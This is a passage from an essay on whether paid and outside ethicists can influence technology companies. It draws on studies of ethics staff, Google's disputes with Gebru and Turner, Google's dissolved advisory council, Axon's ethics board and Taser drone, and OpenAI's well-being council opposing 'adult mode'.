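More recently, *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) used the same method with early-career scientists on a German COVID-19 project. Five people joined, but one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four did 12 weekly exercises and answered the same interview questions before and after. At first, one of them named the security of the facility as a social aspect of the work. By the end, this participant talked about benefits to society and counted anyone in a public space as a stakeholder. That may be a real change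 of outlook, but after three months of questions about society, a participant also knows what kind of answer interests the interviewer.

These trials support only part of premise 3. They suggest that a curious visitor with good questions can draw attention to neglected choices. They are weaker evidence that the visitor needs training in ethics, since the visitors came from several disciplines, including management and political science, and the one in Germany was a public health researcher. They provide even less evidence about objections, because the method requires visitors to keep their own values out of the conversation. Schuurbiers' pointed questions about safety came closer to an objection and started an argument, but he was not asking anyone to give up a product.

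### Whether ethicists have moral expertise

Doubts about training in ethics lead to an older dispute over whether ethicists are experts. One version of the claim is that they know better than other people what is right. A load test can check an engineer's claim that a bridge will hold, but no test will settle an ethicist's claim that selling companionship to lonely people is wrong, and another ethicist may well disagree. A company would therefore be unwise to treat its ethicist's verdicts like an engineer's calculations.

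Premise 3 depends only on the weaker claim that ethicists are better than most people at noticing moral problems, telling them apart and finding the weak point in an argument. McLennan and colleagues ask for little more than these skills. They want the ethicist to clarify ethical issues, which they define as points on which people are uncertain or disagree about what to do or how to understand a moral concept.

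In *Should ethicists be inside or outside a profession?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that outsiders can do even that much. He wrote the essay in 2007 in reply to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had said that scientists should be free to do what they want and that preventing the harm was a job for politicians.

Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that moral judgement in a technical field develops through use, much as programmers develop a sense of good code by writing it. People who do not do the work miss that practice and lack the technical concepts needed to state the hardest problems. He adds that professional ethicists have a bad incentive, because nobody will pay them to say that saving lives is good, so they make ethics complicated enough to need a specialist. He concludes that anyone who advises AI developers on ethics should also be an AI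 developer, and that if philosophy has something to add, some developers should study it.

On this view, a company that wants to bring ethics inside the profession would do better to look for engineers who care about the consequences of their work and protect them from managers who rush them. Having a philosopher work alongside the engineers does not make ethics part of the profession.

Peter McCluskey replied in the comments that the argument implied he should ignore what the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes about AI ethics and listen only to people such as Demis Hassabis. He preferred to treat professional expertise as one piece of evidence among others. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood what bioethicists do, since most of them help hospitals with particular cases and sometimes advise doctors on what to tell a patient with cancer.

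The laboratory studies support each side in part. Scientists with years of practice had not noticed some of their own decisions until an outsider asked, so technical skill does not guarantee moral attention. Yudkowsky agrees that technical skill is necessary but not sufficient. But the outsiders worked hard to understand the science. Christine Luk took a graduate course in physics during her first study. Conley learned a standard technique for copying DNA, and the trust she earned let her ask more searching questions. Neither had to become a career scientist to be useful. A philosopher can learn what a reward signal is and how an A/B test can mislead. A critic of AI products probably needs to know that much, but may not need to be able to train a model.

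### Getting an objection to someone who can act

Ali and colleagues' interviewees seldom met open hostility, and most of their coworkers said they wanted to help. But the interviewees lacked senior support. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for a new dataset or a fairness test.

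Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model and shortly before releasing it, so any changes were rushed, if there was time to make them at all. Interviewees said their suggestions could influence the whole direction of a product when the team asked for advice while still working out the idea. Reorganisations were also frequent, and the doctoral student had three bosses during a three-month internship. Because ethics staff had little formal authority, they relied on knowing the right people, and a reorganisation could break up relationships that had taken months to build.

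Persistence could also be risky. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees said colleagues from marginalised groups often faced more of this pressure.

Ahlawat and colleagues reached similar conclusions after interviewing 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. All were based in the United States. They included engineers, product managers and researchers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The interviewees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One scientist, whom managers had brought in three months before a major launch, remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

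Both studies rely mainly on the memories of ethics staff, who may underrate product managers' reasons for saying no. But outside auditors of algorithms report something similar. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

If premise 4 often fails because ethicists lack authority, a company could give them that authority. Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied required an ethics review before release. Staff and senior leaders read the product team's documents closely, asked about results that looked cherry-picked, and could insist on essential changes. This helps, but ethicists still don't win every dispute. The scientist who had three months to work in was at a company with well-defined release procedures. At another launch, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a generative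 AI product. The product team kept the feature it most wanted to sell and accepted the stricter recommendations elsewhere.

These interviews describe companies as they were by mid-2023. OpenAI has since strengthened its formal reviews, but a critic with an ordinary objection to a chatbot may still have to persuade the product team.

The ethics staff had learned that the most effective argument for a change was that a law required it. One interviewee said that one lawyer could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff also presented ethical problems as faults in the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make something better. A public crisis also gave ethics staff unusual power for a while.

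Objections that fit none of these descriptions rarely succeeded. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if fixing an unfairness would hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. Some staff narrowed their requests in advance. Many also thought they should supply information and leave the final decision to product managers.

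A critic of the companion chatbot could use any of the successful arguments to persuade the product team to improve the chatbot's answers to suicidal users. But those arguments would add little support to the objection that lonely people should not be spending their evenings with it, at least until something went publicly wrong. So the habits that help an ethicist satisfy premise 4 can undermine premise 3, which assumes a critic who is free to object. An ethicist who raises only what the team is likely to accept may improve many products without ever questioning their purpose.

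## Whether a critic paid by the company can stay independent

An ethicist who asks only for what the team is likely to accept may be choosing which disputes are worth having, or she may be afraid of losing something, most obviously her salary. But a critic can depend on a company in at least four ways, and working unpaid removes only one of them.

### Four kinds of dependence

First, a critic may soften her objections to keep her pay. A consultant who thinks that nobody should sell the companion chatbot to lonely people may write only that it needs clearer warnings if her contract comes up for renewal next month. The bioethicist Carl Elliott describes a similar pressure in medicine in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001). Commercial boards that review drug trials typically don't guarantee their members a fixed term, so a board can drop a member who objects.

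A critic may also depend on access. An unpaid academic who tests early versions of the chatbot knows that the company may not invite her back after a harsh article. She may soften the article and tell herself that she will do more good by staying.

Some assessors need the company's permission to publish their findings. If an assessor finds that heavy users see their friends less often, the company may remove that finding as confidential, and readers learn only that the assessor studied "social effects". In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, 2025).

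Finally, an in-house ethicist needs her colleagues' goodwill, because engineers who dislike her can stop answering her questions. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on interviews with 75 people who work with technology, some of whom regarded ethics paperwork as a chore. Ethics work gained some respect when people turned it into automated measurements, but colleagues tended to dismiss objections based on personal experience. An ethicist who notices this may report the chatbot's error rate and keep quiet about a harm she can't measure.

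### The dirty hands argument

Philosophers speak of "dirty hands" when someone can do good only by taking part in something wrong. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher, 2023) applies the phrase to ethicists who work for large technology companies, take their money or rely on their platforms. Its argument has roughly four premises.

1. An ethicist has found a serious harm that the companies help to cause, and wants to correct it.
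2. Correcting it takes power, which the companies have. An ethicist who works with them can talk directly to the people who could make the change.
3. Working with a company also supports it. The ethicist makes its products more attractive, or makes the company look open to criticism.
4. That support can strengthen the business behind the harm and hold back other remedies, such as regulation.

The most promising way to correct the harm may therefore also make it less likely that anyone corrects it.

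Premise 3 is more plausible for a famous philosopher than for an unknown contractor. Premise 4 depends on the kind of harm. If the chatbot gives bad answers to suicidal users, an ethicist who helps improve those answers has achieved her aim, and it hardly matters that the company benefits. But if she objects to selling companionship at all, her improvements may help the company sell it. The argument therefore applies most strongly to critics who question a product's purpose, as a gadfly does.

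A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would compare the harm the ethicist could prevent inside the company with the support she would give it and the good she could do elsewhere. The ethicist should also consider who would take the job if she refused. Another philosopher might lend the company just as much credibility, so refusing would have little effect on it. Accepting would achieve little too, unless she would raise objections that her replacement would not. She may also overestimate her chances of preventing harm because, as Sætra and colleagues warn, people inside a company tend to become absorbed in minor problems and technical details.

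On the duty-based reading, the ethicist should follow only rules that everyone in her position could follow. Sætra and colleagues argue that a rule of allying with big technology companies could undermine itself, because if every ethicist followed it, the companies would gain power and legitimacy and the problems would remain.

That prediction is plausible. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had unusual influence during public crises, and such crises would probably be rarer if every critic were on the payroll. But the opposite rule has a similar defect. If every ethicist refused to join, none would see a product before its release, and Sætra and colleagues accept that companies can dismiss outsiders as cranks. Many innocent choices, such as becoming a dentist, would also be disastrous if everyone made them. Everyone could follow a narrower rule, such as joining only while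 enough critics remain outside, without undermining it. So the duty-based reading gives ethicists a reason to divide the work, but it doesn't show that any particular ethicist is wrong to join. Sætra and colleagues favour a combination of inside and outside work, along with stronger government regulation.

They also suggest that an ethicist imagine challenging the company, privately and then in public, and ask whether it would resist, do nothing or punish her.

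### Two employees who challenged Google

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender about the dangers of ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left the company that December.

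Google and Gebru disagree about how she left. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, which included learning whom the managers had consulted, and Google refused them and accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Widder also calls it a firing, while Sætra and colleagues say Google seems to have forced her out.

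On either account, the managers who decided whether employees could publish the paper worked for a company building the kind of model the paper criticised. Dean may have been right about the missing research, but outsiders could not tell whether the decision was based on the paper's quality or on Google's commercial interests. The paper still appeared in 2021. Bender worked at a university and did not need Google's permission. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

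Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, got a different response. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes trying to stop Google from letting the US military use its AI for any lawful purpose, which he thought would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He organised a petition to Dean, signed by about 250 colleagues, and had lunch with Dean. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner says he never received their assessment. He resigned after news organisations reported in late April that Google had signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose". The contract said that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

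In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis said that a more dangerous world made it necessary to work with governments. He also said that DeepMind had not changed its basic principle that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that Google removed its explicit bans on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in 2025.

Turner was not employed as an ethicist, and readers have only his description of the private conversations. But he questioned an aim, chose the issue himself and persisted for months while Google paid him, so a paid employee can sometimes act as a gadfly. He also reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026. Bloomberg had seen records showing that an internal ethics review preceded the withdrawal, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. If the review was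 the real reason, a formal procedure led Google to change course, which Turner's persistence had not done.

### Ethics-washing and Google's outside council

Google had also tried asking outsiders for advice. Kent Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (26 March 2019) announced a council of eight people who would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

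Many people objected to James because of her views on transgender people, immigration and the environment. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reports that another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, declined his place four days after the announcement. Google employees started a petition the next day, and nearly 2,500 signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met. The company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

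Some critics thought the council would have failed no matter who was on it. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told MIT Technology Review that such a council needs the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change so quickly. Bryson (2019) was more hopeful in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, where she says the members were going to spend a whole day testing a proposed policy on face recognition.

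The council became a standard example of ethics-washing, which means using the appearance of ethical review to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing decisions. Biddle and colleagues define the term by behaviour, as advertising a commitment to ethics and not acting on it, because outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions. Under their proposed test, an ethics office has power if it helps the company deal with uncertainty, if nobody else could easily do its work, and if closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business. They call an office without this power merely symbolic. Google's council would have failed the test, since its members were unpaid and could only make recommendations.

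The test seems too strict. The visitors in Fisher's laboratory trials would also have failed it, yet most of those studies recorded practical changes. Google's council might have persuaded someone too, but nobody can now find out. Biddle and colleagues suggest some questions for investigators that are more useful than the general test, such as whether an ethics office has ever refused to approve a project and whether other departments obey it.

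The petition did change Google's decision, and the people who signed it were paid employees of the company. Thousands of them acting together had an influence that neither Gebru nor eight unpaid advisers had, though Google ended up with less outside advice as a result.

### Whether the philosophers hired in 2026 are for display

Critics have made a similar accusation about the philosophers now joining AI companies. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, which draws on articles in Wired and The Atlantic, reports a fear that companies hire them to look responsible and to suggest that their models are advanced enough to interest serious people. In *Thinkers Into Hinkers*, Akyol (2026) worries about the effect on the philosophers themselves, arguing that institutions can turn critical thinkers into people who apply an existing framework without asking whether it is legitimate.

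One answer is that the philosophers do work the company needs. Someone who helps write a model's values influences how it treats millions of users, and the company would have to replace that person if they left. Some companies have also kept to their stated principles when doing so seriously hurt them. In 2026 Anthropic, which employs several philosophers, refused to drop contract limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's ethical commitments aren't only for show, though the philosophers may have had no part in the decision.

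The accusation still holds in a narrower form. Biddle and colleagues describe an ethics office that has real power but loses it whenever a deadline is at stake. A company could similarly let philosophers decide how a chatbot comforts the bereaved but give them no say in whether to release it. Their work would be genuine, but the company would mislead the public if it cited their employment as evidence that it releases products responsibly. The best evidence against the accusation would be a documented case in which a company delayed or abandoned a product because one of its philosophers objected.

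### The bioethicists who advised biotechnology companies

Bioethicists had the same argument a generation earlier. In the late 1990s Geron, a California company, was paying for research at three universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Its executives expected a public dispute, and in 1998 Thomas Okarma, a vice-president, set up an ethics advisory board (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*). In *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999), the board's members unanimously judged that such research could be ethical under certain conditions. They published their reasons in a bioethics journal, which also printed dissenting views.

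A competitor, Advanced Cell Technology, was less open. Ronald Green, a professor of religion who chaired its ethics board, said he had power because he could protest publicly if the company broke the board's guidelines. But he would not give a reporter a copy of the guidelines, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2001), so outsiders had to rely on him to tell them about any breach.

Elliott thought paid advice of this kind would destroy public trust in bioethics. He described how the drug company Eli Lilly withdrew its annual $25,000 gift to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, after the centre's journal published essays criticising how doctors prescribed antidepressants. Some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had published the essays anyway. Elliott reported that others thought institutes would eventually side with their funders if they faced enough such choices.

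Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist, compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who earn their fees from companies but need a reputation for honesty. Elliott replied that a second accountant can detect false accounts, whereas nobody can reliably tell whether an ethicist changed her mind because of an argument or because of money. He added that whether the money actually influenced her did not matter, just as a policeman who accepts money to ignore a speeding driver has taken a bribe even if he then writes the ticket.

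Defenders of consulting relied on something like premise 2 of the dirty hands argument. Two professional associations set up a task force but did not endorse its report, *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002). The task force argued that bioethicists could influence companies only by being "part of the dialogue" (quoted in *Not So Public Relations*, 2003). Laurie Zoloth, a task force member who had served on Geron's board, made the related point in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that bioethicists had urged companies for years to examine their conduct, and now companies were asking for help.

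Elliott was not persuaded. In the London Review of Books, he pointed out that eight of the task force's ten members had done such consulting and declined to name their clients. Friends assured him that their advice had stopped unethical practices, but said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving examples. He had never read an ethics article that criticised the industry funding it.

That last remark is one reader's impression, which he did not present as a survey. The comparison with bribery also depends on the ethicist owing the public a neutral judgement. Nobody expects neutrality from a company's lawyer, and an ethicist who is openly an employee deceives no one. Elliott accepts that the question of corruption would not arise if bioethicists were simply hired to advise their clients. The objection is much stronger when a company presents paid advisers to the public as independent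 judges, or when the advisers also comment on the industry as professors without disclosing the payments.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to disclose the payments so that readers can discount a critic's opinion if they wish. Elliott objects that disclosure only makes the payments look normal. It also does nothing to reduce a critic's fear of losing the money.

A fixed term would protect a critic from being dismissed for one unwelcome opinion. The case for fixed terms rests mostly on common sense, and Elliott himself knew of no evidence that commercial review boards, whose members lacked them, did worse than volunteer boards in hospitals and universities. A fixed term is also of little use unless the company guarantees that the board itself will continue to exist. Google appointed its council for the rest of 2019 and dissolved it after nine days. Elliott once served on a hospital's research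 board that quarrelled repeatedly over giving placebos to severely ill psychiatric patients. The hospital eventually dissolved the board and appointed new members.

Third-party funding would address the problem of pay more directly. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, suggested to MIT Technology Review that Google and other companies put part of their profits into a common fund for research on AI ethics. No single company could then punish a researcher by withdrawing a grant. The Hastings Center is slight evidence that having several funders helps, since its editors published the essays even though Lilly was its largest corporate donor. But contributors to a common fund might all dislike the same conclusion, such as that nobody should sell companion chatbots. Outside funding also doesn't give a critic access to unreleased products.

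A right to publish has better support, because it lets other people check a critic's reasoning. Geron let its advisory board publish, although the board's verdict suited the company. A company may reasonably want to remove trade secrets first. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that is one assessor's experience. Gebru's case shows the risk of letting a company also judge the quality of the criticism. Advisers who are free to speak can also resign publicly, as most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022.

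The remaining proposal is to have critics both inside and outside. In VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020), a writer who had accused technology companies of co-opting ethics researchers partly retracted the accusation and admitted to having overlooked how much those researchers resisted from within. Cooperation between inside and outside critics got the paper on language models published and had some effect in Turner's campaign. Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and the New York Times reported that this added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

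But Turner also asked well-known researchers outside Google, and an international association for safe and ethical AI, to make public statements before the company signed its own deal. He says none of them did. Outside critics are free to object, but an employee cannot count on them to do so when a decision is due.

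## What two companies did with their outside advisers' objections

A company can appoint outside advisers to criticize its plans before it makes a decision. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a council on well-being in 2025. Most or all of the advisers in each group opposed a product, but the company went ahead with its plans. Each company later put its product on hold, though the advisers' objections were only one possible reason.

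### Three powers an adviser may have

Advisers have the power to be heard if the company must show them a plan while the plan can still change, and must consider their answer. A company that shows its advisers a companion chatbot the day before announcing it leaves them very little of this power, as does a company that asks them about one use of a product and then sells it for another.

Advisers can stop a release if the company's own rules require their agreement first. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a new model, but Axon's board and OpenAI's council had no such power.

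Advisers' power to resign and say why depends on what they have agreed to keep secret and how much they would lose by leaving. A public resignation can embarrass a company, especially one that has advertised its advisers' names. But advisers can resign only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to listen to them. Threatening to resign may therefore be more useful than resigning, provided the company believes the threat.

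### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon is the largest producer of body cameras in the United States, and about 94 per cent of American police agencies use its Taser, which fires barbed probes and delivers an electric shock that makes muscles contract. The company asked its AI Ethics Board to advise on how its AI products might affect civil rights and civil liberties. Most of the board's members came from professions other than ethics. The nine who eventually resigned included three law professors, a computer engineer, a civil liberties lawyer, several community advocates and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired the board for a time.

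In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on police body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. Studies had found that the technology's error rate varied with a person's race, sex and age. It also matched faces less accurately on live video than in posed photographs.

*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, credits the board with leading Axon to this decision. It adds that protests from civil liberties groups and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and larger technology companies to pause sales of face recognition to the police. Axon might therefore have made the same decision without a board, perhaps somewhat later. Still, the board made a specific recommendation and the company followed it, which is better evidence of influence than most advisers can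 offer.

Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results of the board's work: Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported laws to control licence plate readers, and created a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. The members were describing their own achievements, but they also acknowledged that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

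### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. The company called it Project ION. The board spent about a year on the proposal, and a subcommittee did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted recommendations. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the deliberations in detail. The nine board members who resigned wrote it with the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that works on public oversight of the police.

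Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling a border, did not deserve further discussion. The board chose to examine the use it found most persuasive, which was sending a Taser on a drone when an officer might otherwise shoot an armed person. A Taser has a maximum range of 25 feet, and officers usually have to stand closer than that to hit someone reliably, so an officer who faces an armed person may use a gun instead. With a drone, the person might survive and the officer would be safer.

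The board then designed a trial around this use, with the strictest safeguards it could think of, so that members could vote on a specific proposal instead of on armed drones in general. A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the agency's policy. Officers would have to be at the scene. The public would eventually see video of each incident. Axon could disable the weapon if a customer misused it. All but one member also wanted a legislature to authorise the drone before any police agency in the trial could use it.

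All the members took the drone's possible benefit seriously. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. In the latest year of data, police killed 11 people in Germany and three in England and Wales, so some members thought the case for the drone was much weaker outside the United States.

Much depended on what officers would do without the drone. Suppose a police force sends the drone to 100 incidents a year. If officers would otherwise have fired guns in 20 of them, the drone could save many lives. If they would have fired in only one and talked or waited in the other 99, the drone might save one life while giving electric shocks to dozens of people officers would not otherwise have hurt.

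Axon paid a social scientist to review the research on ordinary Tasers. Only three of the studies could say anything about cause and effect, and they disagreed:

- In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10 per cent overall after officers received Tasers, and they did not use their guns any less. Incidents involving force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
- In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and more severe kinds of force. But this was a training exercise, and officers who know that they are in no danger may behave differently.
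- In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser. The researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random, so more aggressive officers may have been the first to get them.

The studies concerned a handheld weapon, and a drone could make officers either more or less likely to use force. An officer at a safe distance has more time to think and less reason to be afraid. But the board also considered research on military drones suggesting that people who see a target on a screen may feel less responsible for what they do to it. American law judges police force partly by the danger that an officer on the scene could reasonably have perceived. If the drone removes that danger, the usual justification for force weakens, and police agencies might have to write new rules.

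According to a summary by the Policing Project, the board voted eight to four against the trial in May 2022. The four members in favour thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify trying the drone in a few cities. Some of them considered the requirement for democratic approval especially important.

The eight members who opposed the trial doubted that the police would follow the safeguards Axon was willing to adopt, though they did not dispute that the drone could save lives. Many agencies already had rules about Tasers, yet officers had used Tasers on young children and on people in handcuffs. Courts often protect officers from lawsuits, and officers who lose almost never pay anything themselves. Axon could vet the agencies it sold to but not every person they hired. One study found that in an average year, police agencies in Florida employed nearly 1,100 officers who had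 previously been fired from an agency.

The majority also considered what would happen if the trial went well. The board had designed it for an ideal police agency, but the United States has about 18,000 agencies whose quality varies widely, and a successful trial could lead to sales to many of them. Competitors might then offer armed drones without the safeguards, and Axon might have to relax its own to keep customers. The counterargument was that Axon was large enough to set a high standard for the industry if it entered the market first. The majority was worried about a success scenario, meaning what follows if a product works as intended and is widely used. A trial that measured only accuracy and injuries in a few well-run cities would not have addressed that worry.

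### The announcement and the resignations

The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway. Axon had agreed to a public report, and they were starting to write it when a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, particularly in schools. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the shooting had prompted the announcement.

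Under the plan, a school might keep drones behind covers in its ceilings. During an attack, a remote operator would fly one towards the gunman, guided by cameras around the building. Axon expected to have a working demonstration the following year.

The board had briefly discussed schools as a possible use but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards. Axon told the members about the plan shortly before announcing it, and they urged the company to wait. Many thought the idea would not work, because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's probes, and a drone cannot open a classroom door. Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The members also feared that schools would use the cameras for everyday discipline. They had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

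On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote that they had understood their role to be "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its commitment to consult them. Axon then said it was "pausing work on this project" to talk to more of the people affected. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

The order of events suggests that resigning publicly achieved something that advising Axon had not. The board had voted against a much more limited version of the drone, and members had pleaded with the company in private, but it announced the school plan anyway. It paused within days of the nine resignations. But the school plan was also easier to criticise than the trial and much more public, so Axon might have retreated from bad publicity even if everyone had stayed. Pausing was also relatively easy, since the company had no finished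 product to withdraw.

The members had all signed non-disclosure agreements, which would normally have kept them from describing an unreleased product. Because Axon announced the project, they could discuss what the company had revealed. If Axon had continued quietly, they could still have resigned but could not have explained much about why.

Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In January 2023, Friedman and colleagues reported that Smith was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win acceptance for armed drones. Axon was still promoting the drones at its own conference that month.

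### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon's decision about face recognition lasted longer, about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list. The list had 6,341 people the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another 724 with warrants for serious crimes. About 50 officers wore the cameras. The software did not alert them to matches, and trained staff reviewed the results later.

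Smith justified the test by saying that Axon had continued to study face recognition in the laboratory since 2019, that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", and that the company now needed to see how it performed in real conditions. He called the test "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. He wrote that working outside the United States would provide independent insights and help Axon strengthen oversight before any American trial.

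Smith partly answers the board's 2019 objection. If the problem was unreliability, a more reliable system is worth reconsidering, and a company has to test it somewhere. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman, who six years earlier could raise objections with Axon directly as an adviser, told the Associated Press that the company should publish its evaluations. He thought a trial was "a great idea" in principle, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He also thought neither the police nor a supplier should make such a decision alone.

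The police had started the trial without the approval of Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, she said they needed her approval, and they said they did not need it for a trial. Her office received their privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The civilian commission that oversees the police had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection.

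The test was supposed to finish at the end of December. A fault stopped the matching for a week, so the police asked for three more weeks, but it is unclear whether they got them. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* also names the software's maker, whom Axon had declined to identify. In April 2026 Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the test was probably the riskiest algorithmic police surveillance programme she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)). She saw no legal basis for it, but the chair of the police commission disagreed and said the police would report on the test before doing anything further.

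The 2019 advice, helped by public opposition, therefore kept face recognition off Axon's cameras in the field for about six years. But its main objection was that the software made too many mistakes, which matters less as the software improves. An objection to scanning passers-by's faces at all would apply even more strongly to software that made no mistakes. A company that accepts an adviser's conclusion may later reject it, so an adviser who has both objections should state both.

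### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company asked the members to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The eight original members were mainly psychologists, clinicians and researchers who study how technology affects mental health and young people, and none was appointed as an ethicist.

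Some of them had already advised OpenAI informally. When the company was developing parental controls, individual members helped it decide which to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments changed the tone of those messages. This is a modest but clear example of influence, although the only evidence is the company's own account.

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The post surprised OpenAI's employees. Altman argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults" and was not the world's "elected moral police". He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic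 mode*. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, later known as "adult mode", in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and all eight members opposed it. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after forming intense attachments to ChatGPT, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite their concerns.

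OpenAI's tests supported the warning about minors, which concerned a safeguard that might fail. The company planned to use software to estimate users' ages instead of checking their identity. At one point the software classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to adult mode.

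Better age checks would not address the warning about dependence, because a lonely adult could become attached to an erotic chatbot that worked as OpenAI intended. Altman's argument is stronger here, since adults may choose many things that are bad for them, but it is weaker for a product that may reduce a person's ability to stop using it. OpenAI's employees raised similar concerns about compulsive use and chatbots replacing real relationships.

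### Why OpenAI stopped

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical difficulties had also played a part. It said the feature was still coming, but on 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had put it on hold indefinitely.

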